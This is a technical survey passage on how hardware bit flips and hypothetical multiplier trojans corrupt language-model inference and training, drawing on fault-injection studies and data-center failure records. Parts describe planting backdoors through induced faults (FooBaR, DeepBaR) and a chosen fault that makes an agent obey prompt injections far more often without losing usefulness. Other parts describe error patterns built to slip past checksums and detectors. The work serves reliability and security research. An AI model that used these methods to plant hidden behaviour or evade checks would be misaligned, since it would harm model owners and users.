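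In tests by Chai and colleagues, 21.7% of runs with one flipped bit crashed or gave a different output, averaged over six models, as did 85.6% of runs with eight flipped bits. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing such a failure, 1 − 0.783⁸ = 85.9% of runs with eight flips would fail, so the errors apparently neither reinforce nor cancel each other much.

Most of these failures were probably crashes. In a separate test of individual bit positions, flips in the lowest bits crashed about one run in six but caused a silent error in fewer than one in a hundred. The crashes came mainly from wrong memory addresses, which a multiplier array doesn't compute. The tensor-core instruction for multiplying matrices was also among the least vulnerable, so 21.7% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of a random error in a MAC.

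Huang and colleagues changed only the network's own numbers and found small average drops in score on 13 tests. A bit flip lowered the three models' average score by at most 4.2 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 5 points on tests that require longer answers.

### High and low bits

Flips in a few bits cause nearly all silent corruption of the output. In Chai and colleagues' tests on 32-bit registers, flipping the top exponent bit silently changed the output in up to 23.4% of runs with GPT2 and up to 24.2% with Llama 3.2. Flipping the adjacent sign bit had far less effect.

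Huang and colleagues found the same in 16-bit floating point. Phi's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 84.0% without errors and 62.8% with a flip in the top exponent bit. Flips in other bits gave accuracies between 80.5% and 92.9%. Since 92.9% is well above the error-free accuracy, these measurements are noisy, and only the top exponent bit had a clear effect.

Models recovered best from errors in integers, followed by standard 16-bit floating point (FP16), FP32 and BF16. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768, a far smaller error than the same flip causes in BF16.

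Napolean and colleagues flipped bits in integer sums while their model answered 43 medical exam questions that it normally answers correctly, with 86 runs for each group of eight bits. Flips in the lower 24 bits of the sum never changed the text. Flips in the top eight changed the text in 84.9% of runs but the chosen answer in only 5.8%, because the answer comes early in the output, before the error has affected many tokens.

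The model must have tolerated some very large errors. The highest of the lower 24 bits represents 8.4 million, about 146 times the typical sum of 57,600 in the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 inputs.

Clipping protects only some parts of a language model. Xie and colleagues found that the damage from high-bit errors levels off in attention keys, which their system converts back to 8 bits, clipping values that fall outside the 8-bit range. The attention output stays in floating point, so errors there are not limited in this way.

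### From one flip to a wrong output

Chai and colleagues traced one silent error through the processor's instructions. The processor was computing a reciprocal, 1/x, which softmax and normalization also need. It started with an estimate r, computed the remaining error 1 − x × r, and added r times that error to r. Here x was about 5 and r about 0.2, so the remaining error was close to zero.

The experiment flipped the top exponent bit of r just after the processor computed the remaining error. The exponent field rose from 124 to 252, which multiplied r by 2¹²⁸ and made it about 6.8 × 10³⁷. The correction could not repair this because it used the remaining error computed before the flip. A later instruction multiplied r by another number and added the product to a running sum, which became far too large. The run finished normally, but the output was wrong.

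Chai and colleagues count any output that differs by even one token as wrong, and they do not print the text of this output. Wen and colleagues describe what faulty text can look like, though their errors were in weights. Some outputs were meaningless or endlessly repeated tokens. Others drifted from English into Chinese, reasoned fluently but wrongly, or stopped before reaching a solution. Huang and colleagues also saw DeepSeek switch to Chinese after a single bit flip.

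On mathematics problems, the text deteriorated gradually as the error rate rose, first with faulty reasoning, then with language mixing and early stopping, and finally with garbled tokens. On programming tasks, faulty reasoning was the most common failure up to an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit. Above that rate, every corrupted output was garbled.

In a model with eight billion 16-bit weights, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit means about 128 wrong bits. At 10⁻¹², the lowest rate tested, only about one run in eight would contain a wrong bit. Some of the faulty reasoning at that rate may therefore be mistakes the models would have made without injected errors.

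### Layers that feed a normalization step

Xie and colleagues flipped the second-highest bit of the sums in one part of the model at a time. The last matrix in the attention part and the last matrix in the feed-forward part were far more sensitive than the rest. Both add their results to the residual stream, which the model then normalizes. A large error there creates a false spike, and normalization then shrinks all the other channels. An error in the attention scores does less damage because softmax keeps its outputs between 0 and 1.

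Huang and colleagues also found that the last feed-forward matrix was the most sensitive to errors. When they injected errors into that matrix in the final layer, accuracy on BoolQ fell to 76.8% for Phi, 72.1% for DeepSeek and 74.6% for Gemma, compared with 82% to 85% without errors. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the matrix compressing a long list into a short one, which they think concentrates the error. Xie and colleagues' explanation fits more of the evidence, because the last attention matrix is also sensitive but doesn't shorten its list.

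Chai and colleagues measured what share of the errors that changed a component's output also changed the model's output. For the normalization step, the share was generally below 2%, probably because a random bit flip usually hits one channel's value rather than the square root that all channels share. The share was highest for the output layer, which computes the scores of the possible next tokens and has no later layer to dampen its errors. In one model, it exceeded 18% there.

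Wen and colleagues ranked the output layer as less sensitive than the attention and feed-forward parts, but they used the same error rate per bit everywhere, so larger parts received more errors.

### Early and late layers

The studies disagree about which layers are most sensitive. Xie and colleagues found early layers more vulnerable, while Huang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped only when errors were in the last three or four layers, and then only slightly. In Phi, accuracy on the science test was between 81.3% and 82.2% with errors in the first 29 layers, and between 80.2% and 80.4% with errors in the last three.

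The results may conflict because the experiments injected errors differently. Xie and colleagues corrupted the processing of the whole prompt, so an early error could spread to other tokens through attention in all later layers. Huang and colleagues changed one number while the model processed a single token, and later layers could dilute the error.

Chai and colleagues found no common pattern across models in the layers with the highest error rates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rate peaked at close to 30% in the first layer, while in the two Qwen3 models the peaks were in layers 18 and 24. They made 5,000 runs per model, which is fewer than 200 for each of 28 layers, so some of these peaks may be due to chance.

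### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt, storing keys and values for every token, and then uses them to generate the answer one token at a time. Xie and colleagues found that errors in Llama 2 7B did more damage during prompt processing than during generation, because the stored keys and values carry an early error into every later token. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since at a fixed error rate a long prompt receives more errors than a short answer.

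Huang and colleagues also looked separately at the step that produces the first token of the answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over their three models. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and HumanEval of programming tasks.

| Test and faulty number | No error | Reading the prompt | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, activation | 83.7% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% |
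| BoolQ, weight | 83.7% | 82.1% | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| GSM8K, activation | 61.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K, weight | 61.2% | 59.3% | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| HumanEval, activation | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval, weight | 42.4% | 38.2% | 37.4% | 41.9% |

On BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so a later error cannot change it. On the two tests with longer answers, a wrong weight did more damage than a wrong activation because it also affected all the tokens that followed.

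A few tokens in a long answer matter much more than the rest. For one mathematics problem, the researchers injected 100 errors at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. Errors at most positions made almost no difference, but errors at two of them lowered accuracy by up to 10%. The researchers suspect that these sensitive tokens are numbers used in the calculation. A trojan that acted once at an arbitrary point in an answer would therefore usually have little effect.

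### A few large errors or many small ones

Xie and colleagues also kept the total error constant and varied the number of sums it was spread across. A total of one million, for example, could be one error of a million or a thousand errors of a thousand each. In the attention keys, a few large errors and many small ones were both nearly harmless, while a moderate number of medium-sized errors did severe damage. In the matrices that feed normalization, even a few large errors were harmful, and the model worked acceptably only when the total was spread over many small ones.

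They used these results to design a checking circuit that ignores errors the model can tolerate. It added about 1.4% to the area of a 256 by 256 array. In a test at reduced voltage, errors in the attention keys of OPT-1.3B raised its perplexity by 18.54 without the circuit and by 0.29 with it.

### Agents that act on a wrong output

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. It can turn a wrong token into a wrong action, but it may also detect and correct the mistake. Rubey and colleagues ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks. In more than 4,300 of these runs, they flipped two bits in a random weight, an error that the usual memory protection cannot correct.

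On AgentDojo, a test of multi-step tasks, 1.3% to 11.3% of the faulty runs ended in a token storm, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its limit. No agent recovered from a token storm. Agents did recover from 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls, either by noticing that the intended change had not happened or by comparing the call with the tool's specification.

Qwen3.8-27B had the highest rate of malformed calls, 61.4%. But it completed 57% of its tasks with the injected errors and 51% without them, so many of the malformed calls probably had causes other than the flipped bits.

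The errors also made the agents use more computation. On HomeBench, a smart-home test, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the average output grew from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across all three tests, output grew by 38%, and token storms accounted for nearly all of the increase.

Some faulty agents wrote fluent text and valid tool calls but did the wrong thing. One misinterpreted a number, another updated a transaction without justification, and a third escalated a problem to the wrong place. Checking the format of the calls would not catch such mistakes.

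In scenarios designed to reveal harmful behavior, Qwen3.6-27B took harmful actions in 42.2% of faulty runs and 33.3% of clean ones. The rates for the other two models fell slightly with faults. Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

### Random and chosen errors

An average over random bit flips obscures how much their effects differ. When Huang and colleagues flipped a random bit of an activation while Phi was processing the prompt, its accuracy on BoolQ fell by 1.29 percentage points on average. Flipping the top exponent bit lowered accuracy by 21.2 points. One random flip in 16 hits that bit, so it contributes 21.2 / 16 = 1.33 points to the average, which could account for the whole loss. A trojan that always flipped this bit would do about 16 times as much damage as a random error, and its designer would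 not need to know the network.

Napolean and colleagues' results suggest that a trojan that flips a random bit of a 32-bit sum would change the text about 21% of the time but the answer only about 1.5% of the time. An attacker who can search for the right weight can do far more damage, since single flips have reduced seven models to 0% accuracy.

A chosen error can also change an agent's behavior without making it less useful. Rubey and colleagues measured how often agents obeyed prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in the data an agent reads. Random faults barely changed the average rate. They then took one fault that had made Qwen3.6-27B obey an injection and repeated it on all the AgentDojo tasks. The attacks' success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks involving Slack. The agent still completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, compared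 with 56% before.

Random errors can also make a protective circuit look safer than it is. Xie and colleagues' circuit accepts a few errors of any size in parts such as the attention keys, because random errors do little harm there. A trojan might be able to inject more harmful errors without exceeding that allowance.

Checksums have a similar weakness. They compare the sum of a row or column of results with a total that the chip computes separately. If four results at the corners of a rectangle are wrong by e, −e, −e and e, every row and column sum stays correct. Napolean and colleagues tested an existing checksum for 8-bit accelerators. It detected all single flips and at least 93.8% of random bursts, but none of the patterns they designed to cancel out. Their own check, which uses randomly weighted sums, detected them all but slowed the medical model by 30%.

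## Biased arithmetic during training

A multiplication error during inference spoils one answer, or every answer the chip gives while the fault lasts. During training, the chip's results change the weights, so an error can persist even after the network is moved to other hardware. Training also repeats the same calculations many thousands of times, so small errors can add up.

### Where training uses the arithmetic

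Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the network processes a batch of examples and computes the loss. In the backward pass, the chip computes the gradient, which tells how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If a layer computes Y = XW from its inputs X and weights W, the backward pass needs two more matrix products:

dX = dY × Wᵀ and dW = Xᵀ × dY

Here dY is the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. The chip passes dX back to the previous layer and uses dW to update the weights. About two-thirds of the multiplications in training therefore belong to the backward pass, and they run on the same multipliers as the forward pass.

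The system then adds up the gradients from many examples, and usually from many machines, and an optimizer turns the total into an update. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and changes the weight by about

η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate. This last step usually runs on general-purpose circuits. A trojan in the multiplier array could corrupt all three matrix products, but it would affect the update only through them.

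### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose each training step adds an error of size e to a weight. If the sign is random, the errors partly cancel, and after N steps they add up to about √N × e. If the sign is always the same, they add up to N × e. Over 100,000 steps, the total is about 316e with random signs and 100,000e with a constant sign.

An error can also be mostly random but slightly biased. If its random part has size e and its average is b, the accumulated bias exceeds the accumulated random error after about (e/b)² steps. If b is one-hundredth of e, this takes about 10,000 steps, a small part of many training runs.

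Averaging gradients across many chips reduces random errors but not a bias that the chips share. With 1,000 chips, independent random errors shrink by a factor of about 32. If a designer has put the same trojan into every chip, the average still contains the full bias.

The figure of 100,000e is an upper limit, however, because training reacts to errors. Suppose the loss near its minimum rises as ½h(w − w₀)², where w₀ is the best value of the weight. The true gradient is then h(w − w₀), which pulls the weight back towards w₀. With a constant error b in the gradient, simple gradient descent settles at a distance of b/h from w₀. If b = 0.001, that distance is 0.01 when h = 0.1 and 10 when h = 0.0001. A bias therefore moves weights furthest in the directions to which the loss is least sensitive.

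### Updates that disappear

Rounding can also be one-sided. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, and an increase of less than half that gap is lost because the chip rounds the result back to the original value. If a weight is 1 and the optimizer adds 0.003, the chip stores 1. A thousand such updates should raise the weight to 4, but they leave it at 1.

Most weights are much smaller than 1, where representable values are closer together. Near 0.02, the gap between them is 0.00012, so rounding discards updates below 0.00006. Learning rates often fall to about 0.00001 late in training, and Adam's updates are then usually about that size or smaller. Many systems avoid losing these updates by keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32. DeepSeek did this for its language model DeepSeek-V3 and also accumulated the gradients in FP32, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical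 Report* (2024).

Stochastic rounding is another remedy. It rounds 1.003 up to 1.0078 in 38% of cases and down to 1 in the rest, so the results average about 1.003. A fault that changed these odds would be hard to spot, because each result would still be one of the two permitted values. A tester would have to average many results to find it.

### Correct rounding that ruined training runs

For more than two years, users reported that GPT-2 training could fail with FlashAttention in BF16. The loss was normal for several thousand steps and then exploded. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure in a 12-layer model. They replayed the same data in the same order and changed one part of the calculation at a time.

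The failure occurred even when only the second layer used FlashAttention. Computing just one product in FP32, the weighted sum of values inside attention, prevented it.

The bias begins in softmax, where subtracting the highest score gives that score an exponential of exactly 1. If several scores tie for the highest, attention adds several values at full size, and in one of the affected channels nearly all of these values were negative. The sum of two such BF16 numbers can need one more bit than the format has, which by itself would put the sum exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. The rounding rule would round about half of these ties toward zero and half away from it. But small contributions from other tokens push the sum just past the halfway point, so it rounds away from zero. In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact sum is −4.704 and the chip stores −4.719, 0.3% too low.

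This error then enters the gradient of the weights that produce attention queries. For each token T, the gradient error is a number ε_T times a matrix. Qiu and Yao found that the matrices were similar for different tokens and training steps, so the total error is approximately

(ε₁ + ε₂ + … ) × R

where R is the pattern that the matrices share. Over the 100 steps they examined before the failure, the sum in brackets was consistently positive. Step after step, the error pushed the weights in the same direction until they and the activations grew out of control.

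All these roundings followed the standard rule. A tester who compared each stored number with the correctly rounded exact sum would have found no fault in the chip. The same failure occurred on two Nvidia chips and one Huawei chip.

Qiu and Yao's remedy is good evidence for their explanation. When scores tie, it subtracts a different number so that no exponential is exactly 1, which would not change the softmax result in exact arithmetic. The model then trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion, and a larger GPT-2 trained for 100,000 steps. Subtracting a small fixed constant did not work because it introduced a new rounding bias.

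They studied only GPT-2. Gated attention and some other newer designs may prevent the failure by making the matrices less alike. They also suspect that attention sinks contribute, since a token with very high scores is more likely to receive an exponential of exactly 1. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) found that gradients at the first token, the usual sink, are typically 10 to 100 times as large as at other early tokens.

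### Sums with too few bits

DeepSeek ran into a different limitation when it trained DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). The tensor cores of its Nvidia H800 chips keep only about 14 bits when they add FP8 products. They shift 32 products to line up with the largest one and cut off any bits that don't fit. In a preliminary test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

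The later *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts the limit at 13 fraction bits, probably the same figure not counting the leading bit. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) also found 13 fraction bits in Nvidia's FP8 sums by testing the hardware with specially chosen numbers.

With 13 fraction bits, representable numbers near 1,000 are 0.0625 apart. If the running sum is 1,000 and the next product is 0.1, cutting off the extra bits means only 0.0625 is added. A product of 0.05 adds nothing. The sum of many small positive products therefore always comes out too low. Rounding the inputs to DeepSeek's FP8 format can change each input by up to about 6%, but those errors go in both directions.

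DeepSeek worked around the limit by moving the partial sum to an FP32 register after every 128 products, which gives the short sum less time to grow. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a BF16 run over about a trillion tokens. This result is for the whole FP8 method, which also scaled numbers in small groups, so it does not show how much harm the short sums would have done.

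Some accelerators accumulate at low precision by design, while Intel's Gaudi chips always add FP8 products in FP32, according to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025). A saboteur who secretly reduced an accumulator's precision would therefore produce a chip that behaves much like a legitimate product. But DeepSeek's engineers noticed the error from low-precision accumulation on random matrices, and the same test would expose a sabotaged accumulator if its precision were always reduced.

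### Training on faulty machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examines 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they computed wrong results without reporting an error. Some had been healthy at first and begun to fail after use in training. The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. They fixed the order of all calculations so that healthy machines gave exactly the same results and any difference had to come from the fault.

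Errors spread and mix during training, so the researchers used two kinds of synchronization to separate them. In the first experiment, they compared the results of a healthy machine and a faulty one after every attention and feed-forward part, then overwrote the faulty machine's results with the correct ones. In the second, they let errors spread through a whole training step but copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one before the next step.

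In the first experiment, 12 of the 15 machines made errors. An average of 2.9% of the attention outputs were wrong on machine 11, the worst, compared with fewer than one in ten billion on machine 14. The errors came in bursts, and some wrong values were hundreds of times too large. In the second experiment, the gradient error was at most 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

The researchers then trained the models for 2,500 steps without any synchronization. The loss was nearly identical on all machines, but the weights drifted from those on the healthy ones. Machine 13 matched its partner exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly. Most machines drifted at similar rates, although their error rates in the first experiment differed by a factor of millions.

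If the drift came from accumulated errors, the machines with more errors should have drifted faster. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only pushed training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss caused the rest of the drift. The drift is therefore not evidence of a bias. Nor is it evidence of harm, since two sound training runs with different data orders also end up with different weights.

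Fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns a specific task, was a clearer test of harm. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table compares some of the machines on CosmosQA, a reading test. Its two error columns come from the earlier experiments on a different model.

| Machine | Wrong attention outputs | Largest gradient error | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
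|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | none | 90.8% |
| 11 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 3.7% | 90.5% |
| 4 | 0.0000004% | 1.9% | 90.3% |
| 6 | 0.0000002% | 0.4% | 0% |

Machine 6 made far fewer errors than machines 10 and 11, yet it ruined the model on this test and one other. The loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, too late for the model to recover. On machines 4 and 7, similar jumps came earlier and the models recovered. The damage thus depended more on when a large error occurred than on the average error rate.

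Most of the other fine-tuned models were about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. Some of their answers differed from that model's, but usually no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. On ScienceQA, models from several machines differed more than that. The model from machine 9 gave a different answer from the healthy machine's model on 21.5% of questions, compared with 14.6% for a different data order.

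These results are weaker evidence about multipliers than they seem. When Ma and colleagues added checksums to the matrix multiplications, the checks raised frequent alarms on only one faulty machine. On the others, the errors may have been too small for the check to detect, the extra work may have changed the conditions that caused them, or some of the faults may have been outside the multipliers. The checksums needed FP32 because ordinary rounding errors in BF16 set off false alarms on healthy machines.

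### Errors injected into the matrix products

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected errors directly into the matrix multiplications while training Llama-style models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on one Nvidia chip. They flipped a bit in one of a tensor-core instruction's BF16 inputs just before the instruction ran and restored it afterwards, so that only that calculation was wrong.

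Over 1,000 training steps, with bit flips in about one step in ten, exponent flips that changed a number by a factor of 256 or 65,536 raised the loss, and flips in the three highest exponent bits produced NaN. Flips in the sign, the fraction or the lowest exponent bits had no noticeable effect.

The backward pass was far more sensitive than the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues attribute this to the direct effect of a wrong gradient on the weights. The small size of gradients may also contribute. Flipping the exponent bit worth 16 turns a weight of 0.02 into 0.0000003, which removes one product from a sum. The same flip turns a gradient of 0.000001 into 0.066, which could outweigh thousands of correct gradients.

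Training systems usually limit such damage by clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its overall size exceeds a limit. The injected errors caused repeated jumps in the loss even with clipping, but training continued. Without clipping, one huge gradient could make v infinite in Adam's update, η × m / √v. The update then becomes zero, and training stops making progress.

If the size of the gradient is infinite, clipping divides by infinity and sets every gradient to zero. In a large run that combines gradients from thousands of chips, one infinite value could waste every chip's work for that step. The researchers did not test this because they used only one chip.

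The models recovered well from rare errors. Errors in one matrix product of the backward pass raised the final loss from 4.30 to 7.38 when they occurred at every step, to 4.77 at every tenth step, and to 4.33 at every hundredth. Errors at every thousandth step did not raise the loss.

Altenbernd and colleagues also designed a detector that tracks the size of the updates in each group of weights and raises an alarm if the largest of these sizes changes abruptly. To trigger an alarm, the change must be 20 times the average change seen early in training if the gradient has grown by 1 since the last step, but only twice the average if it has grown by 100. After an alarm, the system repeats the step.

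The table shows the loss after 10,000 steps, with errors starting about once every 100 steps and lasting up to five.

| Model size | No errors | Errors | Errors and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, the errors set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The detector prevented this setback and slowed training by only about 1%. The error rates tested were far higher than those that operators of large systems report. The researchers also switched the errors off while the system repeated a step, whereas a trojan that responds to the data could act again if the same chip repeated the step.

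This detector looks for sudden changes, so a steady bias would also be hard for it to detect. If the bias were present from the start, the detector would treat it as normal. FlashAttention's rounding error was a steady bias that built up over many steps, but nobody has tested the detector on it.

### What a saboteur could achieve

The trojans in the earlier sections act on trained networks. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan, for example, replaces weights while the chip runs the network. There seems to be no published demonstration, in simulation or in silicon, of a hardware trojan that biases training, although a lesser-known one may exist. The evidence on what such a trojan could do comes from defects, rounding errors and induced faults.

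A saboteur's easiest goal is to waste a training run. Injected errors stopped training completely when clipping was off, machine 6 ruined two fine-tuned models, and correctly rounded arithmetic ruined GPT-2 runs. The saboteur would not need to know the network, since a few very large gradients harm almost any model. But the owner would see the loss explode, restore a saved copy of the weights and start looking for the cause. The attack would mainly waste time and computing power, unless it happened again after every restart.

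Lowering a model's quality without the owner noticing is harder, because the errors that did lasting harm in these experiments also left visible signs. Altenbernd and colleagues raised the loss of their largest model by 0.08, which makes its perplexity about 8% higher. Clean runs differed by only about 0.001, so an owner who had one for comparison would easily notice the increase. Few owners train a large model twice, and without a second run they might blame the data or the settings. Even without a comparison, though, the detector caught the sudden jumps that the errors caused in the updates. Most of Ma and colleagues' machines left no such signs, but the models trained on them were about as good as those trained on healthy machines. No experiment has yet shown a small, steady bias that makes a model clearly worse while its training looks normal.

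The most difficult aim is to plant a chosen behavior. In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) showed in simulation that induced faults can do this in a small classifier for handwritten digits. During training, they forced some ReLU outputs to zero for half of the images of one digit, so the network learned to associate those zeros with that digit. They then constructed images that produce the same zeros without any fault. The network classified 60% to 100% of these images as the chosen digit, even when the faults had affected only 25 of the 128 neurons in one layer. Its accuracy on normal images stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with 97.3% for a clean network.

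Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024), in *DeepBaR*, extended the method to large ImageNet classifiers. They simulated faults in all the ReLUs of one layer for 90% of the images of the chosen class, which is roughly one training image in 1,100. The best results came from layers near the output:

| Network | Passes over the training data | Altered images classified as chosen | Accuracy before → after |
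|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | 98.3% | 72.4% → 72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 97.9% | 76.1% → 75.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | 88.9% | 74.4% → 74.5% |

DenseNet-121 never gave the chosen class a probability above 10%, so a system that rejects uncertain answers would have stopped the attack. In VGG-19, faults in an early layer worked for only 6.9% of the images.

A trojan in an activation-function unit could force outputs to zero fairly easily, but triggering it at the right time would be much harder. Both studies assume an attacker who watches the training data from outside and sees when an image of the chosen class comes up. The chip needs the label only to compute the loss at the end of the forward pass, after the ReLUs have run. A trojan would therefore have to recognize the class from the activations or receive a signal from tampered software.

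The owner may be able to remove the planted behavior with further training. When Martínez-Mejía and colleagues trained the tampered VGG-19 further on normal images mixed with 1,000 altered ones, the attack's success rate fell to about 5%. They made the altered images using their knowledge of the layer they had tampered with, which an owner would first have to find.

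## Faulty processors in large data centers

The 15 faulty machines on which Ma and colleagues trained their models had all failed a cloud provider's tests. Companies with hundreds of thousands of machines regularly find such hardware, and their records are the best evidence of how long a chip can compute wrong results before anyone notices. As far as the operators know, these defects are all accidental, but a trojan would have to get past the same tests.

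### The first reports

Facebook, now Meta, began investigating silent data corruption in 2018, and in 2021 both Facebook and Google published papers on what they had found. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a commentary, quotes both papers at length. At Facebook, a database was losing files. The decompression software first computed each file's size and skipped any file whose computed size was zero. On one machine, the computed size was sometimes zero for files that were not empty.

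Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a faulty machine whose logs showed nothing unusual. The error seemed random until engineers ran the program on a single core. Core 59 always gave wrong results for certain numbers. It computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². The engineers reduced the program that reproduced the error from 430,000 lines to 60. When they added this test to their regular checks, more machines failed it.

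Google's paper *Cores that don't count* (2021) describes processor errors that manufacturing tests had missed. The errors were noticed after a correct change to a software library made servers use some rare instructions more often, and a few machines kept getting them wrong. One core made a consistent mistake in AES, a standard encryption method. It could decrypt whatever it had encrypted, because the second error undid the first, but any other machine that decrypted the data got gibberish. The core would therefore have passed a test that encrypted a message, decrypted it on the same core and compared the result with the original.

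Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines and withheld the exact rate for business reasons. Facebook reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Both rates are roughly one per thousand machines.

### One processor in 2,800

The first precise figure for the share of faulty processors came from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 32 months of tests on more than a million processors found 3.61 faulty ones per 10,000. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across processor designs, and newer designs were no better.

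Alibaba tested processors on delivery from the factory, on arrival at the data center, and just before they went into service. These tests found 0.78, 0.18 and 2.31 faulty processors per 10,000, respectively. Regular tests during use found another 0.35 per 10,000, all in processors that had passed the earlier tests. The third figure may be so high partly because Alibaba bought some of the processors before the testing program began, so they might have missed the first two stages.

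Many faults appear only under particular conditions. One processor failed a certain test only above 59 °C, and several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. The processor was about 45 °C when idle, and 59 °C was within its normal range. One faulty core made errors only when the other cores were busy, because they shared its cooling and heated it. Errors can also depend on which program is running. On the processor with the 59 °C threshold, seven test programs used a defective instruction, but only two gave wrong results.

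One of the faults closely resembled sabotage of a multiply-accumulate unit. A vector instruction that multiplies and adds in one operation returned wrong results, which caused errors in matrix calculations with 32-bit floating-point numbers.

Most of the errors in floating-point numbers were small because they affected the fraction bits. In 64-bit numbers, 99.9% of the errors changed the value by less than 0.02%, and in 32-bit numbers, 80% changed it by less than 5%. Errors in 32-bit integers were larger, and 40% of them changed the value by more than 100%. Most of the floating-point errors would have little effect on a neural network's output, so accidental defects are a poor guide to the damage from a trojan that deliberately flips the top exponent bit.

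Faulty processors are a better guide than fault-injection studies to how a trojan might behave over time. Those studies often flip bits at random, but a real defect tends to flip the same bits repeatedly, as a trojan with a fixed payload would.

### Counts for AI hardware

Operators that train large AI models usually count incidents instead of faulty chips. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report on Llama 3, which attributes six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to silent data corruption. They also cite Google's estimate that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two, but they do not say how many chips were used.

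The most detailed recent figures come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a detection system that monitored training jobs on about 10,000 GPUs.

| Operator and hardware | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Google, processors (2021) | a few faulty cores | several thousand machines |
| Meta, processors (2021) | hundreds of faulty processors | hundreds of thousands of machines |
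| Alibaba, processors (2023) | 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000 | more than a million processors |
| Meta, GPUs for Llama 3 | 6 interruptions | about 21 million GPU-hours |
| Google, TPUs for Gemini | one event every week or two | unstated number of chips |
| ByteDance, GPUs (2026) | 18 incidents, 13 faulty GPUs | 35 million GPU-hours |

Meta had one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours, and ByteDance had one incident per 1.9 million. This does not mean that ByteDance's chips were worse, because Meta counted only errors that stopped the run, while ByteDance was looking for errors, and most of those it found had raised no alarm in the training software. If the same 10,000 GPUs had done all of ByteDance's work, it would have taken 146 days and 13 of them would have been faulty, more than three times Alibaba's rate for ordinary processors.

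*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger figure from ByteDance, 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months. The figure comes from the company's earlier work on training infrastructure, described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Zheng and colleagues use "implicit" for training that continues but behaves wrongly. Software bugs can also cause this, so it may be that many of the 6,096 errors were not caused by faulty chips.

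Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs. Tests before deployment found only a quarter of them. Another quarter first failed within two months of deployment, another 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. They attribute the late failures to wear, because a GPU that starts making errors usually makes more over time. But the dates are when someone first noticed an error, so some of these GPUs may have been producing wrong results for months before that.

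The GPUs' units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than their tensor cores. Ma and colleagues' checksums likewise raised frequent alarms on only one of their machines. Most of the evidence from fleets therefore concerns circuits other than those that multiply matrices.

Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a matrix multiplication. They repeated it about 920,000 times with the same inputs, and the result was nearly always the correct value, −8.58 × 10²⁰. The rest of the time it was close to zero, infinite, or a large number with the wrong sign. They put the error rate at two in a billion. This must be the rate per number in the output matrix, since even three errors in 920,000 runs would be more than three in a million. The fault appeared only when the inputs were within certain ranges.

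Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs in such clusters, calls the effect of silent errors on training and inference "poorly understood" in the abstract of its talk *Silent errors in large scale LLM training*. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, the developer DeepSeek has warned that such errors can spread unnoticed through many training steps and may lower a model's quality.

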